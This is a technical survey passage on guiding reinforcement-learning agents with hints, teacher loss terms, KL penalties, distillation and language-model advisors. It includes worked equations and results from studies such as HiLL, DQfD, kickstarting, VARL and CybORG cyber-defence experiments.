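Hints can also teach the model to depend on them. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the advice to try factoring an expression with a hint that gives the factors. The second hint does the important step for the model, which may not be able to do it alone later. Their method, HiLL, trains a separate model to write hints and measures how much each correct answer depends on the hint:

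ρ = log(probability of the answer with the hint) − log(probability without it)

If the model's success rate with the hint is p_h, and the average of ρ over its correct answers is ρ_c, then its success rate without the hint is at least p_h × e^(−ρ_c). For p_h = 0.5 and ρ_c = 1, this is about 0.18. The bound describes the model before the update, so it does not predict how much the model will learn. The bound also implies that the most useful hints can't have very low reliance. For example, if a hint raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5, ρ_c must be at least log 50, or about 3.9. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the length of the answer, so the bound no longer applies directly.

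The experiments give better support for penalising reliance. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with no hints during the tests.

| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Hints from a stronger model | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 |
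| HiLL, without the penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Hints suited to the model's current ability gave an advantage over training without hints, but hints from a stronger model did not. With the penalty, the hints became shorter and contained less of the calculation. HiLL's training steps took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as those of GRPO without hints.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses the beginning of a human solution as the hint and trains on equal numbers of problems with and without it. The researchers chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, and used the shortest opening that let it succeed at least once. On competition mathematics without hints, the trained model solved up to 58% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 48% before training.

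They then changed one instruction, telling the model to continue the solution without repeating or rephrasing any of the given steps. With this change, the model solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it. Qu and colleagues think going back over the given steps helps the model reach similar points by itself, where it can use what it has learned about continuing from them. So the hint that gives the best results during training may not be the one that most improves the model's performance without hints.

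### Language models start out trusting hints

An untrained agent attaches no meaning to a one-hot vector, but a language model already understands a sentence such as "my friend thinks the answer is B". *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such hints change the answers of small language models (about 2 to 3 billion parameters). Each question had four possible answers, and the hint named one of them, whether or not it was correct.

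If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, Bayes' rule says that its hint should change the log-odds of the named answer by

log(3r / (1 − r))

The hint should not shift the log-odds if its source is right 25% of the time, which is only guessing, and the shift should be negative for a worse source. The models moved towards the hint even when the prompt described the source as 0% accurate. When the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift should have increased by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 in a Qwen model and 0.40 in a Gemma model. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by about 0.44, enough to move its probability from 50% to 61%. A hint from the user's dog raised them by at least 2, enough to move it from 50% to 88%.

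Training can create this kind of trust. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with one informative and one uninformative source. When they rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer, right or wrong, it began to follow the uninformative source as well. The grounding phase of advice distillation also rewards an agent for following advice, so it requires either a reliable coach or later training that rewards only success at the task.

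## Loss terms: training the policy to agree with the advisor

With an extra input, the agent has to discover from its rewards what the advice means. A loss term skips this step, because each update moves the policy directly towards the advisor's recommendation. The training program minimises

total loss = RL loss + λ × disagreement

The RL loss is the one the algorithm would use without an advisor, such as PPO's. The disagreement term is small when the policy and the advisor agree, and the weight λ sets how much that term counts. At λ = 0 the agent learns from the environment alone.

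### Measuring disagreement

If the advisor names a single action, the usual term is that action's negative log-probability. If a teacher gives every action a probability, the usual term is the cross-entropy

−Σ π_T(a) log π(a)

where π_T(a) is the teacher's probability for action a and π(a) is the agent's. Suppose the agent holds the key, and the teacher gives opening the door a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three actions 0.1. The cross-entropy is 1.39 for an untrained agent and 0.94 for one that matches the teacher exactly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this 0.94, so it is 0 at full agreement. Because the subtracted number doesn't depend on the agent, both terms produce the same updates. An update changes each logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the agent's, which here raises the logit for opening the door by 0.45 and lowers each of the others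 by 0.15.

A reward bonus for the recommended action works only after the agent has taken that action. If the agent takes it with probability 0.01, a bonus of 1 raises its logit by an average of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, per visit. The log-probability term raises the logit by 0.99, a hundred times as much, whether or not the agent tried the action. The term can also act on states the agent has never visited, as long as the advisor has labelled them. Loss terms therefore change the policy quickly, but bad advice also takes effect before the agent has any experience that could contradict it.

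### Where the policy settles when the teacher and the reward disagree

For a single state, a short calculation shows how the two parts of the loss balance. Suppose the agent maximises its expected value minus β times the KL divergence from the teacher:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_T(a))

Here β has the role of λ. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative must equal the same constant c for every action:

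Q(a) − β log(π(a) / π_T(a)) − β = c

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_T(a) × e^(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the teacher's policy as the prior and the action values as the evidence. Yan et al., in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, treat a language model's recommendations as a prior in this way. They report that it cut the samples needed by over 90% when the agent learned from recorded data.

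Suppose the right action has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0, but the teacher gives the right action a probability of only 0.1. With β = 1, the agent chooses the right action with probability 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 0.23. With β = 0.2, the factor e becomes e⁵, or about 148, and the probability rises to 0.94. The agent can therefore overrule a bad teacher if β is small compared with the difference in value.

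In the key-and-door task, that difference is only 0.171 when the agent holds the key. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to dropping the key and 0.1 to opening the door, the agent opens the door with a probability of 0.21 at β = 0.2. The agent opens the door more than half the time only if β is below 0.078. If the teacher's probability for an action is exactly 0, the formula gives 0 at any β, so a teacher that puts all its probability on one action works like a hard mask.

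The divergence in this calculation averages over the agent's own actions and is known as reverse KL. Cross-entropy averages over the teacher's actions, which makes it equivalent to forward KL. The solution is then

π(a) = β π_T(a) / (c − Q(a))

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Some methods use the squared difference between the two policies instead. The table gives the probability of the right action under each term.

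| Disagreement term | Teacher gives it 0.1, weight 1 | Teacher gives it 0.1, weight 0.2 | Teacher gives it 0, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Forward KL or cross-entropy | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Squared difference | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

Forward KL forces the agent to keep some probability on every action the teacher takes, since the penalty becomes infinite if that probability reaches zero. It does not let the teacher rule out an action, because an action the teacher never takes adds nothing to the penalty. With a weight of 0.2, the agent still takes the wrong action 18% of the time, compared with 6% under reverse KL.

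Each of the three terms can change the best policy while its weight is above zero. The squared difference leaves the best policy unchanged if the weight is small enough compared with the difference in value, as in the table, but a designer rarely knows the difference in value in advance. Unlike potential-based shaping, these terms don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so a designer who wants to be sure of keeping the task's own best policy has to remove the loss term.

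### A margin loss for Q-learning

A Q-learning agent has no action probabilities to compare with a teacher's. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, compare action values instead. Their method, DQfD, learns from recorded human play and adds the loss

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the action the person took. The margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only if the person's action has an estimated value at least 0.8 above all the others.

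Learning from demonstrations needs a margin loss because demonstrations leave out most actions. A good demonstration of the key-and-door task never includes dropping the key, so the network's value estimate for that action stays at its initial value. If that estimate is too high, say 1.2, the maximum in the Q-learning update spreads the error to earlier states, as it does when a programmer forgets to mask the maximum. The margin loss pushes the estimates for untried actions below the estimate for the demonstrated one.

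On its own, this loss would rank the actions in each state but would not connect the values of successive states. DQfD therefore combines it with the ordinary Q-learning loss, a ten-step version of that loss, and a penalty on large network weights.

The margin can also distort values that are already correct. In the key-and-door task, the true values of 0.9 and 0.729 still produce a loss of 0.729 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.629, so the updates push the estimates further apart than they should be. The distortion matters less in Atari games, where the values are larger. Even after DQfD takes logarithms of the game's points, a 100-point reward counts as 4.6. Hester and colleagues also apply the margin loss only to the demonstrations, not to the agent's own experience.

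"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" tested its agent, DQfD, on 42 Atari games, with 3 to 12 episodes of human play as demonstrations for each game. DQfD trained on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before it began to play. Over its first million steps of play, it scored higher than an agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, while an agent that only imitated the person did worse than the person in every game.

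The loss term accounts for much of this. On two games, Hester and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to agents that only stored them as extra experience, and those agents did far worse than DQfD. An agent with a cross-entropy term instead of the margin term came closer to DQfD but did not match it.

DQfD keeps its loss term throughout training, but the term doesn't limit the agent to human performance in every game. In Road Runner, the best agents exploit a trick that people don't use, and the best human demonstration scored 20,200 points. DQfD stayed ahead of the agent without demonstrations for 36 million steps and level with it afterwards. The term covers only a few thousand recorded situations in that game, so the agent can learn better actions in other situations.

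### From kickstarting to language-model teachers

A teacher that is a program can label the student's own experience as well as recordings. Earlier work on policy distillation trained a student to copy a teacher on episodes that the teacher played. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) let the student play, compute the teacher's action probabilities in each situation, and add the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's policies to the student's usual loss. The teacher's guidance therefore also covers situations that only a beginner gets into, and the student keeps learning from rewards.

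The agents trained on 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, scored so that 100 is human level. A small network that had reached 39.7 taught a much larger one. The larger network needed 1.39 billion frames to reach a score of 40, compared with 3.26 billion without a teacher. It finished at 56.9, above both its teacher's score and the 51.9 it reached alone.

With a separate expert for each task, the student reached 73.8. One expert learned nothing because rewards in its task, a laser-tag game with a single opponent, were too rare. The training system adjusted each expert's weight automatically and soon reduced this one's to zero. The student still mastered the game, using what it had learned from the expert for a version with three opponents.

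Kickstarting requires training the teacher first. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced this teacher with a language model that had not been trained on the task. In their method, LLM4Teach, the model reads a description of the situation and chooses among five ready-made skills: exploring, going to an object, picking up, dropping and opening. The skills turn this choice into probabilities for the agent's basic actions. The weight λ falls steadily, stays at a low value for a while and then drops to zero.

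In one grid task, only a key of the right colour opens the door, but the language model sometimes recommended the wrong key. Acting alone, the model earned an average return of 0.52, while the student trained with its advice reached 0.77. In a simpler task, the model succeeded almost every time, and the student did no better. The model also gave advice that wasted steps, such as exploring after the agent had found everything, and advice that the agent couldn't carry out, such as picking up a second key while holding the first.

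The skills came from earlier training, so the fairest comparison is with an agent that learned to choose among the same skills without a language model. That agent also solved the tasks, but only after more than 10,000 training rounds.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's advice should include its uncertainty. In a task with two usable doors, students learned faster from probabilities than from a single recommended skill. The probabilities came either from asking the model the same question several times or from its logits, and both worked about equally well. Repeated queries can require a lot of computation. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), which considers the method for cyber defence, points out that one query per possible action is inefficient when there are many actions.

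### A loss that switches off when the critic agrees

*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes VARL, a method that queries its advisor much less often. The model GPT-5 suggests an action for each situation in a batch of recent ones, and the program stores the suggestions. It adds the negative log-probability of a suggested action to the loss only where the suggestion differs from the action that the agent's critic, here an estimator of action values, ranks highest. After a fixed number of steps, usually 30,000 out of 500,000, the program drops the term.

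Without this gate, the RL loss and the advice would sometimes both push the policy towards the same action. The policy would then soon take that action almost every time and stop exploring, and the critic's training would become unstable. For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, the gate closes when the suggestion is close to what the policy would probably do anyway.

The gate does not protect the agent from wrong advice. If the critic has correctly learned that opening the door is better but the advisor recommends dropping the key, the two disagree, so the loss term stays at full strength. In the single-state calculation, this recommendation reduces the probability of opening the door to 1 − λ/0.171, or to zero if λ is 0.171 or more. VARL uses a λ of 10, though its tasks have different reward scales and its loss includes an entropy bonus that keeps some exploration. An agent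 misled this way can recover only after the cutoff.

VARL used about 1,500 suggestions per task, while two methods that learn a reward from a model's judgements used 250,000 and 640,000 samples. It performed about as well as those methods on two simulated robot tasks and better on a third. A real robot arm learned to reach a target in about 3,000 interactions and to push a cube to a given place in 30,000 to 50,000. Wu and colleagues say that VARL leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true of the objective after the cutoff, but they did not test deliberately wrong suggestions, so it is unclear how quickly an agent would recover from them.

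### Two ways to use what a language model writes

In *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025), a language model sets the parameters of a simple policy for the traffic lights at 16 intersections in a simulation of Hangzhou, but never controls the lights. The loss includes the squared difference between this policy and the agent's, with a weight that falls from 0.5 to 0 over the 200 training episodes.

The results provide little evidence about this term's effect, because the agents trained with it also received extra rewards designed by the language model. The average return was 158.9 with both additions and 157.0 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant with four runs per version. A version with neither addition but more varied training scenarios averaged 160.2.

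*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* also starts from a policy written by a language model, but the loss contains no advisor term while the agent practises. Instead, the written policy provides the starting point for the agent's value network and recommends half of the agent's exploratory actions. The other half are random, and the agent takes fewer of both as exploration declines.

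The starting point has two versions. The simpler one trains the network on the successful demonstrations, so at first the agent mostly copies the demonstrated actions. The other trains a copy of the written policy with a cross-entropy loss, runs the copy, and records the return that follows each observation. The value network then starts with that return as its estimate for every action, so its initial estimates distinguish promising situations but don't favor any action. Wiewiora showed that starting from these values is equivalent to potential-based shaping, at least when the estimates are in a table.

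The team tested both on a task where the agent must fetch a key, open a door, put the key down and pick up a box. They damaged the written policy by replacing one or two of its eight skills with random actions. With one damaged skill, agents that began by copying did well at first, collapsed to almost no return after 500,000 to a million steps, and recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million. Agents that started with values alone did not collapse, and most reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. The agent eventually did far better than the damaged policy, even when that policy could hardly find the box and earned only about 0.2.

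Copying may not be the only cause of the collapse. The simpler version also discarded failed episodes and passed rewards back only a few steps per update, while the other version learned from complete returns.

### Staying close to a reference model

The same technique is common in training language models. Yang and colleagues describe the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward as usually coming only at the end. The advisor is often the model as it was before this training, called the reference model. Training maximises the reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from this reference.

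*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for the penalty: it should keep the model's language from drifting, stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, and prevent it from forgetting what it knew. These reasons apply throughout training, so the penalty often stays in place, whereas a teacher's influence normally fades.

The earlier solution also applies if a whole answer counts as one action. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a reference model that solves a problem 10% of the time can improve to 23% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 0.2. If the reference model solves the problem once in a million attempts, the best policy at β = 0.1 solves it only about 2% of the time.

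There are too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so the program estimates it from the answers the model generates. Shah and colleagues show that small differences in how this is done change the penalty's effect. The simplest estimate is log(π / π_ref) for each generated token, where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, but adding it to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.3, the gradient for its logit is 0.7 when the model picks it and −0.3 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The added term therefore only contributes noise, whatever the value of β.

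GRPO, the method that compares several answers to one prompt, commonly uses a different estimate in the loss:

π_ref / π − 1 − log(π_ref / π)

This estimate of reverse KL is correct on average, but its gradient at each token is that of forward KL. In effect, it is the kickstarting loss with the reference model as the teacher.

Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training was stable with the simple estimate in the reward and with the GRPO estimate in the loss. The simple estimate in the loss made some runs unstable, and the GRPO estimate in the reward made training collapse partly or completely. With β at 0.05, the simple estimate in the reward beat GRPO's version by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. Larger values of β lowered the scores. The penalty helped when the model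 trained on answers from outdated versions of itself, which was unstable without the penalty.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

A language model can also learn from a stronger one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes off-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher generated, as the most common method. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it, much as in kickstarting. The student then gets corrections for its own mistakes, which may never appear in a good teacher's text.

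The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) uses two copies of the same model, but only the teacher sees extra guidance about the task. The student learns to predict the teacher's next token. As with privileged teachers in robotics, this method is limited when the student can't work out what the teacher was told.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, small models sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long chains of thought. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids imitation for this reason and puts the teacher's knowledge only in the prompt, so it is an added input rather than a loss term.

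*CoT-Proxy* (2026) keeps the loss term but trains the student only on the teacher's actions, with the reasoning left blank. A KL term keeps the student close to its starting point to preserve what it could already do, so the original model serves as a second advisor alongside the stronger teacher. Students with 4 and 32 billion parameters learned to follow the teacher's approach on software and app-based tasks while still reasoning in their own way.

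### Ceilings, lost exploration and the choice of weight

A loss term that is never removed can keep the agent from surpassing the teacher. Schmitt and colleagues tested several schedules for the term's weight, using the small teacher that had scored 39.7. In the table, "total teaching" is the weight summed over training, where one unit is a weight of 1 applied for a billion frames.

| Weight on the teacher | Total teaching | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion |
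|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Always 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Always 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |

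With a constant weight, the student ended barely above its teacher and more than ten points below an agent trained without one. Among the other schedules, the final score depended mostly on the total amount of teaching, and it fell sharply once that total passed 1. Students that had too much teaching did not catch up in the six to eight billion frames after it ended. All the schedules looked about equally good after a billion frames, so an early check would not have revealed which weights were too high.

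The slow recovery may be partly due to lost exploration. Suppose a student has learned to match a teacher that drops the key 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other three actions. After the teacher is withdrawn, the student opens the door about once in 300 visits, and a policy-gradient agent can learn that opening it is better only on those visits. Tholl and colleagues found a similarly overconfident policy in their comparison of four routes. An entropy bonus, such as the one in Schmitt and colleagues' loss, counteracts this, as do a teacher whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty and a gate like VARL's.

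The right weight also depends on the scale of the rewards, because Q and β appear in the single-state solution only as the ratio Q/β. Multiplying all rewards by ten while leaving β unchanged reduces the teacher's influence as much as cutting β to a tenth would. VARL's standard λ was 10, but on one drawer-opening task it did best with 50 and noticeably worse with 100.

To avoid choosing a schedule by hand, Schmitt and colleagues trained a population of agents in parallel, let weak agents copy the weights and settings of stronger ones, and made small random changes to those settings. This gave the final score of 56.9, close to the scores from the best fixed schedules, but each agent needed its own processor and 150 copies of the simulator.

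## One teacher through four routes: the cyber-defence experiments

Most of the studies so far tried one route on one task, so differences between their results may come from the task rather than the route. Tholl and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by passing the same trained teacher's knowledge to the same kind of agent through four routes: a reward bonus, a mask, a loss term and an added input.

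### The task and the teacher

The agents defend a network of 13 hosts in CybORG, a simulator for research on automated cyber defence. An attacker starts on one user's computer and moves towards an operational server. At each step, the defender chooses one of six measures, such as patching, restoring or isolating, and a host to apply it to, which makes 78 possible actions.

The original CybORG gives only penalties. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) rescales them so that each step earns between −2.5 and 2.5. An episode lasts 32 steps, so the highest possible score is 80. A score of 60 corresponds to about 52 points of penalties on the original scale, and a score of 25 to about 144.

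They made this change partly with teachers in mind. An untrained critic predicts returns close to zero, so if every reward is negative, the first updates make every action the agent takes less likely, including the ones a teacher recommends.

The teacher was a PPO agent that had trained for 100 episodes, long enough to help an untrained agent but short enough for its students to outperform it. Tholl and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 500 episodes each, or 16,000 steps, with the same PPO settings. The agents updated their networks after every eight episodes.

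### How the recommendation reached the agent

In every state, the teacher recommended one action. The table shows how each route used it and how the researchers withdrew it.

| Route | Use of the recommendation | Gradual withdrawal | Abrupt withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bonus | 2.5 for the recommended action, 1.0 for another action on the same host | 10% less per round | after 40 episodes |
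| Mask over one action | multiplies the probability of every other action by c, which starts at 0 | c rises by 0.25 per round | after 32 episodes |
| Mask over one host | does the same to actions on every other host | c rises by 0.1 per round | after 48 episodes |
| Loss term | adds the negative log-probability of the recommended action | weight falls by 0.25 per round | after 24 episodes |
| Added input | appears in the observation as a one-hot vector, a binary number or a fraction | none | none |

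The loss for the policy was

σ × PPO loss + (1 − σ) × teacher loss

with σ starting at 0, so the policy at first learned only from the teacher. The loss also contained the usual entropy bonus. Tholl and colleagues raised this bonus slightly in each guided round, to encourage the agent to explore once the teacher was gone, and lowered it again afterwards. They did not do this for the other routes, so the comparison slightly favours the loss term.

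### What each route achieved

Agents trained with the loss term reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, while agents without a teacher needed about 110 episodes. The guided agents then improved at roughly the same rate as the unguided agents had. The unguided agents caught up by about episode 180.

The mask over one action gave the best start, with a score of about 50. That is the teacher's score, because at c = 0 the agent can take only the recommended action. Scores dropped when the mask ended. The bonuses and the added inputs made no visible difference, and by episode 500 every method had reached about 60.

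The loss term shortened the student's training by about 90 episodes, but training the teacher took 100, so a designer who has to train a teacher first saves nothing with a single student. The method makes more sense if a teacher already exists, if it can teach several students, or if a beginner's mistakes have serious consequences.

The bonuses probably failed because the agent rarely earned them. An untrained agent picks the recommended action about once in 78 steps, or some 16 times in the 40 episodes before the abrupt withdrawal. The bonuses were not too small, since an agent that always followed the teacher would collect 32 × 2.5 = 80 in bonuses per episode, as much as the highest possible score for the task.

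Tholl and colleagues tested only one pair of bonus sizes, and Tholl's master's thesis, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, describes the tuning of the teacher methods as ad hoc. The poor result may therefore be specific to these settings. Martinez and colleagues found that much smaller bonuses did help in a similar task, but they trained their agents about 19 times as long.

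### Did the agents use the added input?

An added input could fail to help because the agent ignores it or because the advice is no use. To find out which, Tholl and colleagues used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many small changes to an agent's inputs, records how the agent's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The model's weights estimate how much each input affected the decision.

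They applied LIME to eight saved versions of each agent, from episode 1 to episode 500. Every test used the same state, in which the attacker controlled three hosts and was one step away from the operational server. The results for episode 500 were as follows.

| Encoding | Number of inputs | Importance rank of the recommendation | Rank of the recommended action in the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
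| One-hot vector | 132 | 2nd | below 4th |
| Fraction | 55 | 20th | 1st |
| Binary number (7 digits) | 61 | 2nd to 26th | below 4th |

The one-hot input had a large effect on the agent's decision, but the agent did not favour the action that the input represented. The thesis suggests that the input may rank highly only because its value is always 1, the maximum for any input. With the fraction, the agent preferred the recommended action, but the input slightly reduced that preference, so the agreement must have come from the other inputs.

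Across the three encodings and eight checkpoints, the recommended action was among the agent's four top-ranked actions in only one of the 24 tests. By chance, this would happen in about one test in 20, so the result is consistent with agents ignoring the teacher.

The test covers only one state, and by episode 500 the agents had overtaken their teacher, so they may have had good reason to disagree with it. The checkpoints at episodes 50 and 100 are more informative because the teacher was still at least as good as the agents, and the agents showed no sign of following it then either. A more direct test would be to change the recommendation and see whether the agent changes its action.

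The agents also had little time to learn what the input meant. An agent without a teacher reaches the teacher's level after about 3,500 steps, and from then on following the recommendation helps less and less. If the teacher recommended all 78 actions equally often, each one-hot entry would be active on about 45 of those steps. An agent choosing at random would take the matching action less than once, on average, in those 45 steps. For most entries, it would never take the matching action while the entry was active, so it could not learn the connection. In practice the teacher favours some actions, which makes the task easier, but 500 episodes may still have been too few.

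### Gradual and abrupt withdrawal

Neither kind of withdrawal was better for every route. Both gave almost the same results with the loss term, and neither made a visible difference with the bonuses.

When the mask covered one action, withdrawing it gradually worked better than removing it all at once. The score fell from about 50 to about 40 but stayed above that of the agents without a teacher. According to the thesis, agents that lost the mask gradually settled about 50 episodes earlier than those that lost it all at once. When the full mask was kept for 48 episodes before fading out, the agents took longer to catch up with the unguided ones.

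The mask over one host leaves six actions available, so the agent can try alternatives while the teacher is still helping. The agent started with a lower score than under the mask over one action, and its score dropped less, but its lowest score was still worse, at about 30. The best version of the one-host mask was the one withdrawn abruptly.

The gradual withdrawal of the mask over one action was less gradual than it sounds. Suppose an agent still gives all 78 actions the same probability. At c = 0, it takes the recommended action every time. One round later, at c = 0.25, the probability of that action is

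1 / (1 + 77 × 0.25) = 0.05

so the teacher has lost almost all of its influence in a single step. With the mask over one host, the first step to c = 0.1 still leaves the recommended host with a probability of 6 / (6 + 72 × 0.1) = 0.45. A smoother schedule for the single action would set the probability of following the teacher directly, for example to 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%. The measured drop was milder than this calculation suggests, probably because the agents had already learned something from the teacher's actions.

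### Why removing a mask lowers the score

While the mask allows only one action, the score measures the teacher's play, not the agent's own policy. Once the mask is gone, the agent has to choose actions itself, and it may have learned very little.

How much the agent has learned depends on how the program uses the mask in the update. Tholl tried three versions of a mask over one action. The best version applied the mask only when the agent chose an action. This is naive masking, which made training less stable in Huang and Ontañón's experiments. The worst version applied the mask to both the old and the new probabilities, which is normally the correct method. When the mask was withdrawn abruptly, this version's score fell below that of the unguided agents at about episode 40.

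The likely reason is that the agent's policy can't learn from a mask that allows only one action. After rescaling, that action has a probability of 1 before and after every update, so the PPO ratio is always 1, however the network changes. After 32 guided episodes, the policy therefore has to start almost from scratch when the mask is removed. With naive masking, an action that does better than the critic predicted becomes more likely in the agent's own policy, so the mismatch works as a crude form of imitation.

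Only masks that dictate the action have this problem, because a mask that removes just the invalid actions still leaves the agent a choice to learn from.

The critic may also contribute to the drop. During the guided phase, it is trained only on states that follow from the teacher's actions. When the agent starts choosing its own actions, it reaches unfamiliar states, where the critic's predictions can be far off. The advantages that PPO computes from those predictions then push the policy in the wrong direction. Later experiments with a language model tested this explanation.

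### Combining two routes

The mask gave the agent a good start but left it unprepared, while the loss term trained the agent's policy but gave it a poor start. The follow-up paper, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, combines the two. It also tests two other pairs, so it covers three of the eleven possible combinations of two or more routes.

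| Combination | Reason for trying it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added input and reward bonus | the bonus rewards the agent for learning what the input means | no visible improvement |
| Added input and mask | the mask makes the agent take the action that the input names | good start, then worse than no teacher |
| Mask and loss term | the loss term prepares the agent for losing the mask | good start and no visible drop |

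The first combination resembles the grounding phase of advice distillation, but it lacks the simple practice tasks, so the agents had to learn what the advice meant while defending the network. The bonus also shrank in every round. LIME again showed no sign that the agents had learned this meaning. At episode 300, the recommended action was the agent's second choice, but the input for that recommendation was only 60th of 132 in LIME's ranking.

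The mask makes the agent act like the teacher from the first episode, and the loss term trains the agent's own policy to choose the same actions. The loss term also removes the main problem with naive masking, which is that the mask distorts the PPO ratio. While σ is 0, the PPO loss has no weight in the policy's update, so the distortion has no effect. It matters again when σ rises, but by then the agent's policy is close to the teacher's and the mask changes its behaviour less.

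Agents without a teacher caught up with this combination at about episode 170, around the same point as with the loss term alone. The mask improved performance in the first 20 or so episodes but did not make the advantage last longer.

### A language model as the teacher

The follow-up replaced the trained teacher with Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with additional training on cybersecurity. This removes the need to train a teacher in the simulator. The team chose it from four such models by scoring their answers to 100 questions by hand. It scored only 45.5 out of 100.

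The model needed a carefully designed prompt. It tended to choose hosts with "enterprise" in their names even when the instructions gave priority to the operational server, so the team replaced all names with labels such as "host4" and "action2". It also tended to choose hosts that appeared early in the prompt, so the team listed the most important hosts first. The final prompt defined every action and gave each host's distance from the operational server. It is therefore unclear how much of the result comes from the model's knowledge of cybersecurity and how much from the people who wrote the prompt.

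The mask and the loss term stayed at full strength for 32 episodes and had faded out by episode 64. When the model recommended a single action, the agents started well, but their later scores varied widely between runs. To find out why, the team examined the policy of an agent trained for 80 episodes on the model's recommendations alone.

| Agent | Most likely action | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
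| Trained on the language model's recommendations | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Trained without a teacher for 100 episodes | 21.64% | 8.53% | 5.52% |
| Trained without a teacher for 10,000 episodes | 54.86% | 21.91% | 8.86% |

The loss term causes this overconfidence, because the negative log-probability of the recommended action is lowest when that action has a probability of 1. The guided agent was far more certain after 80 episodes than the unguided agent was after 10,000, although its teacher was often wrong.

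The follow-up paper attributes the instability to the fact that a small change to such a policy's top logit greatly changes the other probabilities. The change is large only in relative terms. Lowering the top logit by 1 multiplies the other probabilities by about 2.7, but their total rises only from 0.04% to 0.11%. The lack of exploration is probably a bigger problem, because an agent with this policy in every state would try another action only about once in 2,500 steps, or once in 78 episodes.

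### Teaching the whole distribution

A teacher whose answers reflect its uncertainty should produce a less extreme policy. Querying the teacher repeatedly, as LLM4Teach does, would have taken too long with 78 actions, so the follow-up takes the action probabilities from a single answer.

When the model writes the number of an action, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program keeps the probabilities of the six action numbers and rescales them to sum to 1. It does the same for the 13 host numbers, then multiplies each action probability by each host probability to get a probability for each of the 78 combinations. The loss term becomes the KL divergence between this distribution and the agent's policy.

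Multiplying the two sets of probabilities can favour an action that the model itself did not favour. Suppose the model gives similar probabilities to restoring host 4 and patching host 8, and writes "restore" first. Its host probabilities then favour host 4, because they depend on the word already written. The product therefore gives a high probability to patching host 4, which was neither of the original options.

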